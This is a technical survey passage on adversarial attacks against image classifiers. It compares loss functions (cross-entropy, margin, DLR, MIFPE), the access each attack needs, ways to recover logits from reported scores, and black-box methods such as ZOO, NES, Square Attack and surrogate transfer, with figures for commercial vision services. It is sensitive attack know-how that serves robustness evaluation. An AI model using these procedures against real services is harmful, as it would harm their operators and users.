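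Yu and Xu argue that using more of the logits makes an attack stronger, and that the margin loss and DLR are weaker because they leave some out. They tested this by enlarging the logits until all but a chosen number of classes underflowed, and the attack was stronger when more classes remained. But enlarging the logits also changes the relative weights of the surviving classes, so the test cannot separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of scale. MIFPE may well be the better loss on these networks, but its advantage there is weak evidence that rounding was the cause.

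### T-MIFPE: deriving the scale

Yu and Xu chose t = 1 by experiment. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to derive the best value, t*, which they recompute at every step. Their loss, T-MIFPE, has four cases, depending on whether the attack is targeted and whether it has already succeeded.

Until an untargeted attack succeeds, the important part of its gradient is the direction that closes the gap between the true class and its strongest rival. When the logits are scaled by c = t/Δ, the coefficient of that direction is c(1 − p_y), where p_y is computed from the scaled logits. The derivation assumes that the rounding error has a fixed maximum size, so maximizing the coefficient minimizes the relative error. A small t makes c small, and a large t makes 1 − p_y small, so the best t lies in between.

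Let d_j be the amount by which class j's logit falls short of the largest logit. Setting the derivative of the coefficient to zero gives:

t* = Δ·B·(B − 1) / D

B = sum_j exp(−c·d_j)
D = sum_j d_j·exp(−c·d_j)

This equation defines t* implicitly, because B and D both depend on c, which depends on t. A program therefore has to solve it numerically.

With two classes, the only shortfall other than zero is Δ. This gives B = 1 + exp(−t) and D = Δ·exp(−t), and the equation reduces to:

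t = 1 + exp(−t)

Starting from t = 1 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side gives 1.37, 1.25 and 1.29, and the values settle at about 1.28. The coefficient there is 0.278/Δ, compared with 0.269/Δ at t = 1, so the t = 1 used in MIFPE's experiments achieves about 97% of the maximum. In the four-class example, t* is about 1.05. It can be higher when many rivals are tied, for example about 2.1 with ten classes and nine equal rivals.

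The four cases use two rules. Here λ is the underflow threshold from the earlier table, 103.3 for 32-bit arithmetic.

| Attack | Current state | Choice of t* |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | True class still leads | Solve the equation above |
| Untargeted | Label already wrong | The larger of 1 and λ·Δ / (largest logit − true class's logit) |
| Targeted | Target does not yet lead | The larger of 1 and λ·Δ / (largest logit − target's logit) |
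| Targeted | Target already leads | Solve the equation above |

In the two middle rows, the relevant coefficient keeps growing with t, so the rule makes t as large as it can without causing underflow. Suppose the untargeted attack has reached (2.4, 2.6), where class 2 leads and the true class is second. Then t* is 103.3, the softmax gives class 2 a probability of almost 1, and the logit gradient is (−1, 1, 0, 0), which is the gradient of the margin loss. But the second row has no effect on robust accuracy, because an evaluator counts an input as a failure as soon as the model mislabels it.

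The derivation's assumption about rounding is weak. Floating-point rounding error is roughly proportional to a number's size, so multiplying a gradient by a constant does not usually make it more accurate unless the gradient was close to underflow. The subtraction p_y − 1 has a roughly fixed error when p_y is near 1, but multiplying the result by c multiplies that error too. The equation finds the scale that gives the largest coefficient, which need not be the scale with the smallest relative error.

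Yu and colleagues measured very little benefit from T-MIFPE over MIFPE. On the TRADES network, robust accuracy was 53.27% with both losses. The largest improvement in their comparison was 0.19 percentage points, and T-MIFPE was slightly weaker than MIFPE on both ImageNet networks. They ran only untargeted attacks, so the rules for targeted attacks remain untested.

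## What access each objective needs

The attacks described so far assume white-box access. A classifier normally outputs probabilities and keeps its logits internal, so people often say that an attacker needs access to the model's internals to optimise the logits but not to optimise cross-entropy. For example, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, call the Carlini–Wagner attack's need for logits a limitation, because an outsider sees only the probabilities.

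Needing the value of the loss at a given input is a different requirement from needing its gradient, which shows how to change the input. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) explain that the Carlini–Wagner attack is white-box because its loss contains logits and because minimising that loss takes backpropagation through the network. FGSM and PGD also need backpropagation when they use cross-entropy. Attackers who can see exact probabilities have little need for logits.

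### The gradient

The input gradient of any of these losses combines how the loss changes with each logit and how each logit changes with the input. An attacker can compute the first part for cross-entropy from the exact probabilities, because the logit gradient is those probabilities with 1 subtracted at the true class. For the margin loss, the attacker needs only the names of the top two classes to compute this part.

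The outputs at one point do not reveal how each logit changes with the input, which depends on the weights. If class 2 had weights of (4/3, 0) instead of (0, 2), its logit at (3, 2) would still be 4, so the classifier would return the same four probabilities.

| | Original classifier | Class 2 weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at (3, 2) | 0.875, 0.118, 0.006, 0.001 | 0.875, 0.118, 0.006, 0.001 |
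| Input gradient of cross-entropy | (−0.245, 0.232) | (−0.087, −0.005) |
| Input gradient of the margin loss | (−2, 2) | (−0.67, 0) |

Raising the second feature is half of the right change to the input when attacking the original classifier, but it does not help against the altered one. An attacker who sees only the outputs cannot tell which classifier they are attacking, whichever loss they use. They have to estimate the gradient from many queries or take it from a surrogate model, and both methods work with either loss.

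An evaluator who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of any loss in this report with one backward pass, so access is not a reason to choose cross-entropy for a white-box robustness test.

### Recovering the gaps between logits

The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so an attacker can recover the gap by taking the logarithm:

log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j

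In the example, log(0.8749 / 0.1184) = 2, which is the logit margin. For the third class, log(0.8749 / 0.0059) = 5, so the DLR loss is −2/5 = −0.4, the same as from the logits. Liu and colleagues use this identity to show that the Carlini–Wagner objective has the same value with logits or log-probabilities. The confidence parameter κ also keeps its meaning, because it is a gap between logits.

The substitution alone does not make a black-box attack possible, contrary to their conclusion, because their attack passes the loss to Adam, which needs a gradient that a list of probabilities does not supply. Chen and colleagues make the same substitution but also estimate the gradient from queries.

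The logarithm is essential. Without it, the gap between the top two classes in the example is 0.8749 − 0.1184 = 0.7565, and the objective becomes f2, which often failed in Carlini and Wagner's test of seven objectives. Adding the logarithm turns f2 into f6, which never failed. Chen and colleagues argue that the logarithm helps because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and taking logs reduces this dominance while preserving the order of the classes. The identity is a stronger justification because it shows that the logarithm removes the distortion completely.

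A service may also divide its logits by a temperature before the softmax, for instance to make its stated confidence match how often it is right. An attacker who does not know the temperature can recover only the logit gaps divided by it. With a temperature of 2, the margin in the example would appear to be 1. The DLR loss would still be −0.4, because rescaling the logits does not change it.

### The lost offset

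Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits' common offset cannot be recovered from the probabilities. A loss built from gaps between logits does not need the offset, but an objective on a single logit does, such as one that raises the target's logit z_t and ignores the rest. Ozbulak and colleagues used this kind of objective to produce their images of a "radio" with very large logits.

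An attacker who sees only probabilities can sometimes guess the offset between the log-probabilities and the logits, which is the same for every class. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, wanted to copy a classifier by training a second network to match its logits. They estimated the logits by subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities from each one, which gives the true logits if those average zero. On three image networks, the true logits averaged within 0.00002 of zero, so the recovered logits were off by no more than about that much. Plain log-probabilities were off by 3.9 to 5.0, more than the typical size of a logit in those networks.

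This mattered for copying because the training loss compared the two networks logit by logit. The original network was 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the copy reached 88.1% with the corrected logits and 73.2% with plain log-probabilities.

Training with cross-entropy tends to produce an average near zero. The entries of its logit gradient sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, gradually shrinks that sum. It is a tendency rather than a rule, and the four-class example does not follow it:

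| Class | Logit | Log-probability | Log-probability minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 6 | −0.134 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −2.134 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −5.134 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −7.134 | −3.5 |

Each corrected value is 2.5 below the true logit because the true logits average 2.5. That average changes with the input, so raising the corrected value for class 2 is a different objective from raising the logit itself. The logit's input gradient is (0, 2), so a sign step with a budget of 0.6 changes only the second feature and reaches (3, 2.6), which is still classified as class 1. The corrected value's gradient is (−0.5, 1.5), and a sign step with the same budget reaches (2.4, 2.6), which fools the classifier. An attacker therefore loses little without access to the single logit, because the probabilities provide better objectives.

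### Rounded, saturated and missing scores

The reported probabilities limit how well the recovery works. The table shows what an attacker can work out about the example at (3, 2) if they know that there are four classes and that class 1 is the true one.

| Output | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four probabilities, exact | 0.134 | −2 | −0.4 |
| All four, to two decimals: 0.87, 0.12, 0.01, 0.00 | about 0.139 | about −1.98 | about −0.44 |
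| Top two, exact | 0.134 | −2 | −0.41 to −0.36 |
| Top one, exact | 0.134 | −3.04 to −1.95 | −1 to 0 |
| Label only | 0 to 1.39 | below 0 | −1 to 0 |

Rounding to two decimals barely affects the margin here, because both probabilities are large compared with the rounding error. The third class is less certain, since a score of 0.01 could stand for anything from 0.005 to 0.015. The fourth class's probability rounds to zero, so its log-probability becomes minus infinity. We can tell only that its probability is below 0.005, which puts its log-probability more than 5.1 below the top class's, while the true gap is 7.

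The strongest rival class's score also rounds to zero when the classifier is confident enough. If that class holds all the remaining probability, this happens once the logit gap exceeds about 5.3 for scores given to two decimal places, 9.9 for four and 19.1 for eight.

Rounding also hides small changes. If the example's input moves in the direction (−, +), the four rounded scores do not change until each feature has changed by about 0.015, when class 2 goes from 0.12 to 0.13. The loss that the attacker measures therefore changes in steps, like the classification error, although there are many more steps. Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient by moving one pixel up and down by 0.0001. The same probe on the example's first feature changes the true class's probability by about 0.00004. Rounding to two decimals would almost always hide that change, while rounding to eight would preserve it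 to three significant digits. An attacker facing rounded scores can use larger probes, but the gradient estimate will be less accurate.

As the attack nears the decision boundary, the margin becomes easier to estimate. At (2.6, 2.4), the rounded scores of the top two classes are 0.59 and 0.40, so the margin is between 0.37 and 0.41 (the true value is 0.4). The other two classes now round to zero, so the DLR loss can no longer be computed.

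Saturation can remove information from a confident classifier's scores even when nobody rounds them on purpose. How much survives depends on how the service stores and prints small numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, a logit gap of 20 between the true class and its rival makes the true class's probability p_y exactly 1, so −log p_y is 0. The rival's probability is still about 2.06 × 10^−9, and its negative log gives back the gap of 20. An attacker who computes cross-entropy from p_y alone therefore loses its value before losing the margin, which is the reverse of what the common statement would suggest. The attacker can still recover cross-entropy from the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities.

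Ozbulak and colleagues prove that the softmax output stops changing with the largest logit once that logit's class has probability 1. Their proof assumes that every other probability is zero by then. This is true of scores with a fixed number of decimals, but with 32-bit scores the other probabilities keep changing until the largest logit exceeds the others by about 103.

Beyond that point, the margin can't be recovered from the output. In the example with logits a hundred times larger, the output is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the gaps of 200, 500 and 700 all become infinite. Liu and colleagues had this problem with distilled networks, where the loss started at infinity. They added a small constant to every probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This makes the loss finite but doesn't restore the original gaps. With a constant of 10^−10, all three rivals appear to trail by 23.

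Adding random noise to the image at each step helped more, presumably because some of the noisy copies had unsaturated outputs. On a network distilled at T = 5, noise raised the success rate from about 20% to over 85%. At T = 100, the noisy attack succeeded only about 35% of the time. These results do not show whether attacks failed because of missing values or missing gradients, since saturation destroys both.

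Many services truncate their output to the k highest scores. Cross-entropy against the true label needs only the true class's score, so it can be computed whenever that class is in the list. The margin loss also needs the highest score among the other classes. If the list shows only the true class, the other classes' probabilities sum to 1 − p_y, and the margin loss lies between the two bounds given earlier for the soft margin.

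Cross-entropy can require less access than the margin in untargeted attacks. When a service returns only the top label and its score, an attacker can compute cross-entropy exactly but can only bound the margin. This advantage usually doesn't extend to targeted attacks, which lower −log p_t, because the target usually starts far down the ranking and a short list of top scores omits p_t.

An attacker who sees only labels, without scores, cannot compute either loss. The attacker can tell only whether an input is misclassified, but can still locate the decision boundary by finding where the label changes.

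### Access levels compared

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, sorts model feedback into complete scores, top-k scores and labels alone. The table adds white-box access and direct access to the logits.

| Access | Losses the attacker can evaluate | Losses the attacker can differentiate exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All | All |
| Logits | All | None |
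| Full probabilities, exact | Cross-entropy, margin and DLR, but not a single logit | None |
| Rounded or top-k scores | Cross-entropy if the relevant class has a non-zero score; margin if its strongest rival does too; DLR if the top three classes also do | None |
| Label only | None, only the classification error | None |

An attacker can have complete scores and unlimited queries but not the weights. Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's own computer inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that keeps the weights encrypted. The attacker therefore cannot compute the exact gradient of either loss.

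### What image services return

Truong and colleagues write that most commercial services return a probability for every class, because users find probabilities easier to interpret than logits. Suya and colleagues think services are most likely to return only the top-k scores. They point out that Google's image service uses tens of thousands of labels, few of which would interest an ordinary user, and that Clarifai's models return scores for at most 200 classes.

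The services' documentation is closer to the second description. Google Cloud's sample response for its Vision service lists five labels for a street scene, with scores from 0.87294734 for "Street" to 0.7133322 for "Alley". Amazon's Rekognition returns each label's name, a confidence in per cent and the broader categories the label belongs to. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Rekognition leaves out labels below 55% confidence by default and returns at most 1,000. An example in AWS's *detect labels* gives "flower", "plant" and "tulip" a confidence of 99.0562 each.

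These scores are precise enough to reveal small changes, with seven or eight decimals from Google and the equivalent of six from Amazon. But neither set is a softmax output, since Google's five scores add up to about 4.09 and Amazon's three to almost 300%. Such services attach several labels to one image, so the scores need not sum to 1, and the ratio of two scores may not reveal the difference between their logits.

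Many multi-label classifiers pass each logit z separately through the sigmoid function, s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If a service does this, an attacker can recover each logit as log(s / (1 − s)), whereas softmax probabilities determine the logits only up to a shared additive constant. The logit for "Street" would be 1.93. The documentation does not establish that either service works this way, and the three identical scores for the tulip suggest that Amazon processes its scores further, perhaps by copying a label's confidence to its broader categories. An attacker can still use the scores as a loss without knowing how they relate to the logits, for instance by lowering the score for "Street".

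Customers can also train their own Rekognition classifiers. These return only labels above a confidence threshold, as AWS explains, but the caller can change it. According to Quantargo's copy of the client software's help text, *rekognition detect custom labels*, a threshold of 0 returns every label regardless of confidence, so the threshold doesn't hide labels from an attacker who can set it.

### Hiding scores as a defence

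Rounding the scores or returning only the label leaves the decision boundary unchanged, because it alters the output after the classifier has made its decision. In the example, (2.4, 2.6) fools the classifier whether the service returns four exact probabilities, probabilities rounded to two decimals, or only the label 2. The model's true robust accuracy and the result of a white-box test are the same in all three cases.

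Hiding scores does force an attacker to use more queries to find such an input, which may help a service that charges for queries or limits them. The little evidence available suggests that hiding scores does not stop a determined attacker. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks, with a limit of 100,000 queries, against a model that returned only its top label and that label's score. They adapted a strong attack that normally uses all the scores, and it clearly beat the best earlier attack for this setting. An existing attack that used only the label mostly did better still.

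Extra information cannot hurt an attacker, who can ignore it, so the result shows how little work has gone into attacks on top-k scores. The survey includes only one earlier paper with a method designed for them. The result also means that a model owner who switched from publishing the top score to only the label would have gained no protection against the best attack in that comparison.

Distillation accidentally hid the scores of Liu and colleagues' networks. Attacks on the network distilled at T = 100 mostly failed when they used its saturated probabilities. But adversarial inputs made on the T = 5 network fooled the networks distilled at higher temperatures about as often as they fooled the T = 5 network itself, so the saturated scores had only made adversarial inputs harder to find.

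A model's owner can hide the logits from everyone else and may still be able to use them to detect attacks. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) reports two targeted attacks on ResNet-50, each run for 100 steps. Confidence in the target reached 100% within a few steps, but the largest logit kept rising far beyond its range for genuine photographs. The paper proposes flagging any image whose top logit is unusually high for its class. A threshold of five interquartile ranges (the spread of the middle half of the values) above the upper quartile flagged no genuine images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The method catches only attacks that continue long after they have succeeded. An attacker who stops as soon as the label changes, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does with κ = 0, need not produce an unusual logit.

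## Generating adversarial inputs without gradients from the target

An attacker who cannot backpropagate through the target can either query it many times and infer from its scores how the loss changes, or compute gradients on a surrogate model whose weights they have and try the resulting input on the target. With queries, the attacker can use a cross-entropy or a logit loss, provided the reported scores are precise enough to show small changes. On a surrogate, the choice of loss determines how far the attack continues past the surrogate's decision boundary, which matters a great deal in targeted attacks.

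### Finite differences

The simplest way to estimate a derivative is to move one input value slightly up and slightly down and compare the losses:

∂L/∂x_i ≈ (L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)) / 2h

Here h is a small number and e_i is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. In the four-class example at (3, 2), with h = 0.1, raising the first feature gives a margin loss of −2.2 and lowering it gives −1.8, so the estimate for the first component of the gradient is −0.4 / 0.2 = −2. Two more queries give 2 for the second component, so four queries recover the whole gradient, (−2, 2).

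Each pair of queries gives the slope along one input dimension, so a full gradient takes two queries per dimension. Inception v3 has 268,203 input values, so a single step takes 536,406 queries, and a 20-step PGD run would take more than ten million. An attacker who has the weights can compute the same gradient with one backward pass.

At each step, ZOO, the attack by Chen and colleagues, picks 128 input values, estimates their derivatives and updates only those values with Adam, so it never estimates the full gradient. The loss is the Carlini–Wagner objective with log-probabilities in place of logits, and the differences between classes are the same for both. On large images, the attack optimises a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size, which cuts the number of values to optimise from 268,203 to 3,072. For difficult images, it later switches to finer grids and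 samples more often from the regions that have changed most.

Saturation also affects finite-difference estimates. If p_y rounds to 1 at both query points, an attacker who computes cross-entropy from p_y alone estimates a slope of zero, while the log-probability margin can still give the correct slope.

On small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Both succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image in the untargeted test, with average L2 distortions of 0.200 for ZOO and 0.180 for the white-box attack, and ZOO's targeted success rate was 96.8%. Against Inception v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with about three times the white-box distortion. Each of those runs had a limit of 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries, which is fewer than it would take to estimate one full gradient.

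Chen and colleagues tried only one targeted attack on ImageNet, in which they altered an image of a bagel so that the classifier labeled it "grand piano". They chose this image because the untargeted attack had failed on it. The targeted attack first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. This shows that such an attack is possible, but a success rate can't be estimated from a single image chosen for its difficulty.

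### Natural evolution strategies

Instead of moving one pixel at a time, an attacker can move all of them at once in a random direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, do this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising without derivatives. They draw n random vectors u_i from a normal distribution, query the target on both sides of the image along each one, and average:

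g = (1 / 2nσ) · sum_i (P(x + σu_i) − P(x − σu_i))·u_i

P is the probability of the target class and σ sets the size of the noise. Each difference measures the slope along u_i, and multiplying it by u_i gives that direction's contribution to the gradient estimate for every pixel.

The same calculation works with the example's margin loss, whose true gradient is (−2, 2). Along u = (0.5, −1.2) the slope is −3.4, which contributes (−1.7, 4.08). Along u = (1, 0.5) the slope is −1, which contributes (−1, −0.5) and has the wrong sign for the second feature. The average of the two is (−1.35, 1.79), which has the right signs. With only two features this saves no queries, since it also takes four. On an image, the attacker can choose the number of queries per step regardless of the number of pixels, but the gradient estimate is noisier. With 100 queries per gradient, a limit of 10,000 queries allows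 100 steps of PGD.

Ilyas and colleagues use the probability p_t rather than its logarithm. In Carlini and Wagner's test, objectives built from raw probabilities often failed because their gradients varied so much in size. The NES attack avoids this by using only the sign of the gradient estimate. The gradient of log p_t is the gradient of p_t divided by p_t, a positive number, so for small σ both objectives give the same sign step.

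If the service returns only its top label and that label's score, an attacker who submits an ordinary photograph will not see the target class's score. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from an image of the target class. Their attack repeatedly moves this image as close to the original photograph as it can without losing the target label, then takes NES steps to raise the target's score so that the image can move closer again. It stops when the image is within the permitted distance of the photograph and still has the target label.

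**Label only.** Without scores, the attack uses the same procedure but replaces the probability with a measure of how well the label survives noise. It adds random noise to the image many times and averages the target class's rank. When only the top label is visible, this means counting how often the noisy copies keep the target label. In the example, if class 2 is the target and the noise changes each feature by up to 0.5, 68% of noisy copies fall in class 2 at (2.4, 2.6) and 92% do at (2.2, 2.8). Both points have the same label, but the higher share at the second point indicates that it is further from the boundary. Each evaluation of this substitute loss takes many queries, and a gradient estimate needs many evaluations.

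On Inception v3, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, the targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of images when the attacker could see the scores for all classes, 93.6% with only the top score and 90% with only the top label. The median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624 and then to 2.7 million. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Clarifai, an image-recognition company, charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22, $113 and $6,500 in the three settings.

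The paper reports that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation methods. ZOO's 3.9 million queries for the bagel image are about 340 times the NES median, which is consistent with that claim. But the comparison is uneven, because ZOO also minimises the L2 distance and the bagel image was harder to attack than a typical one.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispense with gradient estimates altogether. Their attack is a random search: it proposes a change, queries the target once, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The L-infinity version works as follows:

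1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of each stripe shifted by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour channel.
3. Set the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε accordingly, and clip the pixels to their valid range.
4. Query the target. Keep the new image if the loss has improved and discard it otherwise.
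5. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule until the label changes or the queries run out.

For a 299-pixel image and the usual settings, the squares shrink from 67 pixels a side to 4 over 10,000 queries. Almost every pixel stays at the limit of the perturbation budget throughout, so the attack uses no queries on small changes to pixel values.

The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies a small filter at every position in the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole filter. With 36 pixels to change and a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square completely covers 16 filter positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle covers 14 and a 3-by-12 rectangle covers 10. On a ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 401 queries when it changed scattered pixels with independently chosen signs, 93 when it used single-coloured rectangles of random proportions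 and 73 when it used single-coloured squares.

Random search depends only on whether the loss improves, so any two losses that rank inputs in the same order give the same run. For example, an attacker can use either p_t or log p_t, even though their gradients differ in size. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't affect a search with the margin loss, because the ranking stays the same, but it can affect a search with cross-entropy, because it changes each rival class's relative weight in the loss.

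Andriushchenko and colleagues use the margin loss for untargeted attacks but cross-entropy for targeted ones. They found that targeted attacks needed more queries with the margin loss, especially on ImageNet, and suspect that the highest-scoring non-target class keeps changing, so that successive changes cancel each other. The search never accepts a step that worsens the margin, so it cannot undo its progress, but progress may be slow. Lowering the highest-scoring non-target class improves the margin little if another is just behind it, whereas cross-entropy improves when a change slightly lowers many of the 999 non-target ImageNet classes. The paper does not report query counts for the two losses side by side.

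The table compares the attacks on Inception v3. ZOO minimised L2 distance, while the others used an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The figures date from 2017 to 2020, so they don't show how few queries an attacker needs today.

| Attack | Scores seen | Goal | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All | Untargeted | 88.9% | at most 384,000 |
| NES | All | Targeted | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
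| NES | Top label and score | Targeted | 93.6% | median 49,624 |
| NES | Top label only | Targeted | 90% | median 2.7 million |
| Square Attack | All | Untargeted | 99.7% | median 24 |
| Square Attack | All | Targeted | 100% | median 2,859 |

On VGG-16, another ImageNet network, the untargeted median was 1 query, so the opening stripes alone fooled it on at least half the images. These networks are undefended, which makes them easy to fool. The attack is weaker in L2, where the targeted version failed on 33.5% of images, more than either of the two older attacks in the comparison.

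Square Attack is also useful to evaluators who have the weights, because defences that spoil the gradients do not affect it the way they affect gradient-based attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the MNIST networks from the original PGD paper, which were trained against L-infinity changes, with an L2 budget of 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts left a robust accuracy of 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. Where PGD works well, Square Attack comes close but needs far more effort. Under the L-infinity budget of 0.3, it left 88.25% on the same network design, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box result at the time, and took up to a million queries per image. Square Attack is the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack.

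### Attacking a surrogate

A surrogate attack may need no queries to the target. The attacker runs a white-box attack on their own network and relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial inputs made for one network to fool others.

The attacker needs to do more than change the surrogate's label, because the target's decision boundary is in a different place. Suppose the surrogate is the four-class example and the target is identical except that class 1 has weights (2.4, 0). The surrogate assigns the input (2.4, 2.6) to class 2, but the target's logits for classes 1 and 2 are 5.76 and 5.2, so it still predicts class 1. Moving the input further in the same direction makes the target misclassify it too, once the logit for class 2 leads by about 0.9 on the surrogate. An attacker who cannot see the target doesn't know how large this lead must be, and so has a reason to make it as large as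 the budget allows.

Raising the confidence parameter κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack can help adversarial inputs transfer from a surrogate to the target, but it does not guarantee transfer. Chen and colleagues trained surrogates for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 targets and attacked them with κ = 20. Although the surrogates had the same architecture as the targets, only 26.7% of the targeted attacks transferred on MNIST and 5.3% on CIFAR-10. The surrogates' training started from just 150 images, which probably made them poor copies.

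Untargeted transfer attacks mostly use cross-entropy. It suits them because its gradient grows as the attack succeeds and continues to move the input away from its original class after the predicted label has changed. In targeted attacks, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds.

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the logits of 50 images during targeted attacks on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other classes grew rapidly for a few steps, then stayed about the same while all the leading logits fell together. The attack's success rate on a different network, DenseNet-121, also levelled off, rising from 27.0% after 20 steps to 40.2% after 100 and 42.7% after 300.

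### Keeping the margin growing

Zhao and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler objective that maximises only the target's logit z_t, which Weng and colleagues use as their main comparison. Its gradient with respect to the logits is 1 for the target and 0 elsewhere, however confident the surrogate is. In Weng and colleagues' runs, the target logit's lead over the others grew throughout the attack, and the success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 71.8% after 300. The other classes' logits also rose considerably, since the objective does not penalise them.

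Logit calibration keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits so that the softmax does not saturate. Weng and colleagues test three versions:

- **Temperature:** divide every logit by a constant T, such as 5 or 10.
- **Margin:** divide every logit by the current gap between the two largest.
- **Angle:** drop cross-entropy and minimise the angle between the surrogate's last-layer features and the target class's weight vector.

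The margin version uses the same divisor as MIFPE. Once the target class has the largest logit, its rescaled probability cannot exceed 0.73, so the objective can always be improved further.

The table below shows, for two classes, how strongly each objective pushes on the target class's logit as that class's lead over the other changes. The margin column treats the divisor as a constant.

| Target's lead | Cross-entropy | T = 5 | Margin | Single logit |
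|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.080 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.0036 | 0.013 | 1 |

Weng and colleagues attribute the stall to this fading gradient, but the explanation is incomplete. Their attacks take sign steps, which ignore the gradient's length, and at a lead of 10 the gradient is still far too large to round to zero. Momentum may be part of the cause. If the code adds up raw gradients across steps, the large early ones will outweigh the small later ones, and the attack will keep following an outdated direction.

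Rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient. At T = 1, a rival whose logit is 5 below the strongest rival's gets less than 1% of the strongest rival's weight. At T = 5 it gets 37%, so the attack moves away from many classes instead of one or two. This might help if the target network ranks the rivals differently.

The temperature experiments suggest that the gradient's direction matters. When inputs generated on ResNet-50 were transferred to DenseNet-121, success after 300 steps was 19.5% at T = 0.5, 42.7% at T = 1, 77.8% at T = 5 and 72.3% at T = 100. At very high temperatures every class has nearly the same probability, so the gradient points towards the target class's weight vector and away from the average of all the weight vectors. In a trained network that average is close to zero, so the direction is nearly the same as for the single-logit objective, which had a similar success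 rate of 71.8%. The single-logit gradient never fades, so if that were all that mattered, this objective should have done at least as well as T = 5.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Every attack used momentum, random image resizing and gradient smoothing, all standard ways to improve transfer. The table gives targeted success after 300 steps.

| Surrogate → target | Cross-entropy | Single logit | T = 5 | Margin | Angle |
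|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 42.7% | 71.8% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 29.1% | 62.4% | 66.1% | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 4.6% | 10.9% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.3% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Inception v3 → DenseNet-121 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% |

Replacing plain cross-entropy matters much more than which replacement is used. Combining T = 5 with the angle objective gave the best result when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (82.4%), but did badly with VGG-16 as the surrogate.

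Transfer rates also depend on how difficult the target class is. When the target was the class the model ranked second for the original image, plain cross-entropy transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 77.4% of the time, and the single-logit objective 83.7%. When the target was the lowest-ranked class, cross-entropy fell to 7.0% and the single logit to 52.4%. Margin calibration, which Weng and colleagues recommend as the safest general choice, fell to 23.0%, while a fixed temperature of T = 10 still reached 62.5%. An attacker who has to hit an unlikely class would therefore do better with a fixed temperature.

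### Larger logits and success on the target

Scaling up the surrogate's logits enlarges every margin without changing any adversarial input, so a larger margin on the surrogate does not measure success on the target. Results with the angle objective are also evidence against logit size as the cause of transfer. This objective ignores the length of the feature vector, which scales the logits, but with ResNet-50 as the surrogate it does about as well as the objectives that raise the margin directly.

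Ozbulak and colleagues call an adversarial input "over-optimised" when the attack keeps optimising it after the model gives the target class 100% confidence. Their Carlini–Wagner runs, with κ = 40, raised the logits further than the iterative sign method, which reached full confidence sooner. They measured these logits on the network under attack. A transfer attack over-optimises on purpose, but it does so on a surrogate, and an extreme logit there may correspond to an ordinary one, or to the wrong class, on another network. Their logit-based detector would catch a transferred input only if it also produced an extreme logit on the target.

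Transfer rates depend heavily on the pair of networks. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, no objective in the table succeeded more than 3.3% of the time on any of the other three networks. In a further test that added a stronger form of image variation, attacks from ResNet-50 succeeded 53% to 57% of the time on average across nine targets, but never more than 1.7% of the time on the two adversarially trained ones. Weng and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, using all four of their networks together as the surrogate. Of 100 images, 16 reached the target class with the single-logit objective, 15 with T = 5 and 12 with margin calibration.

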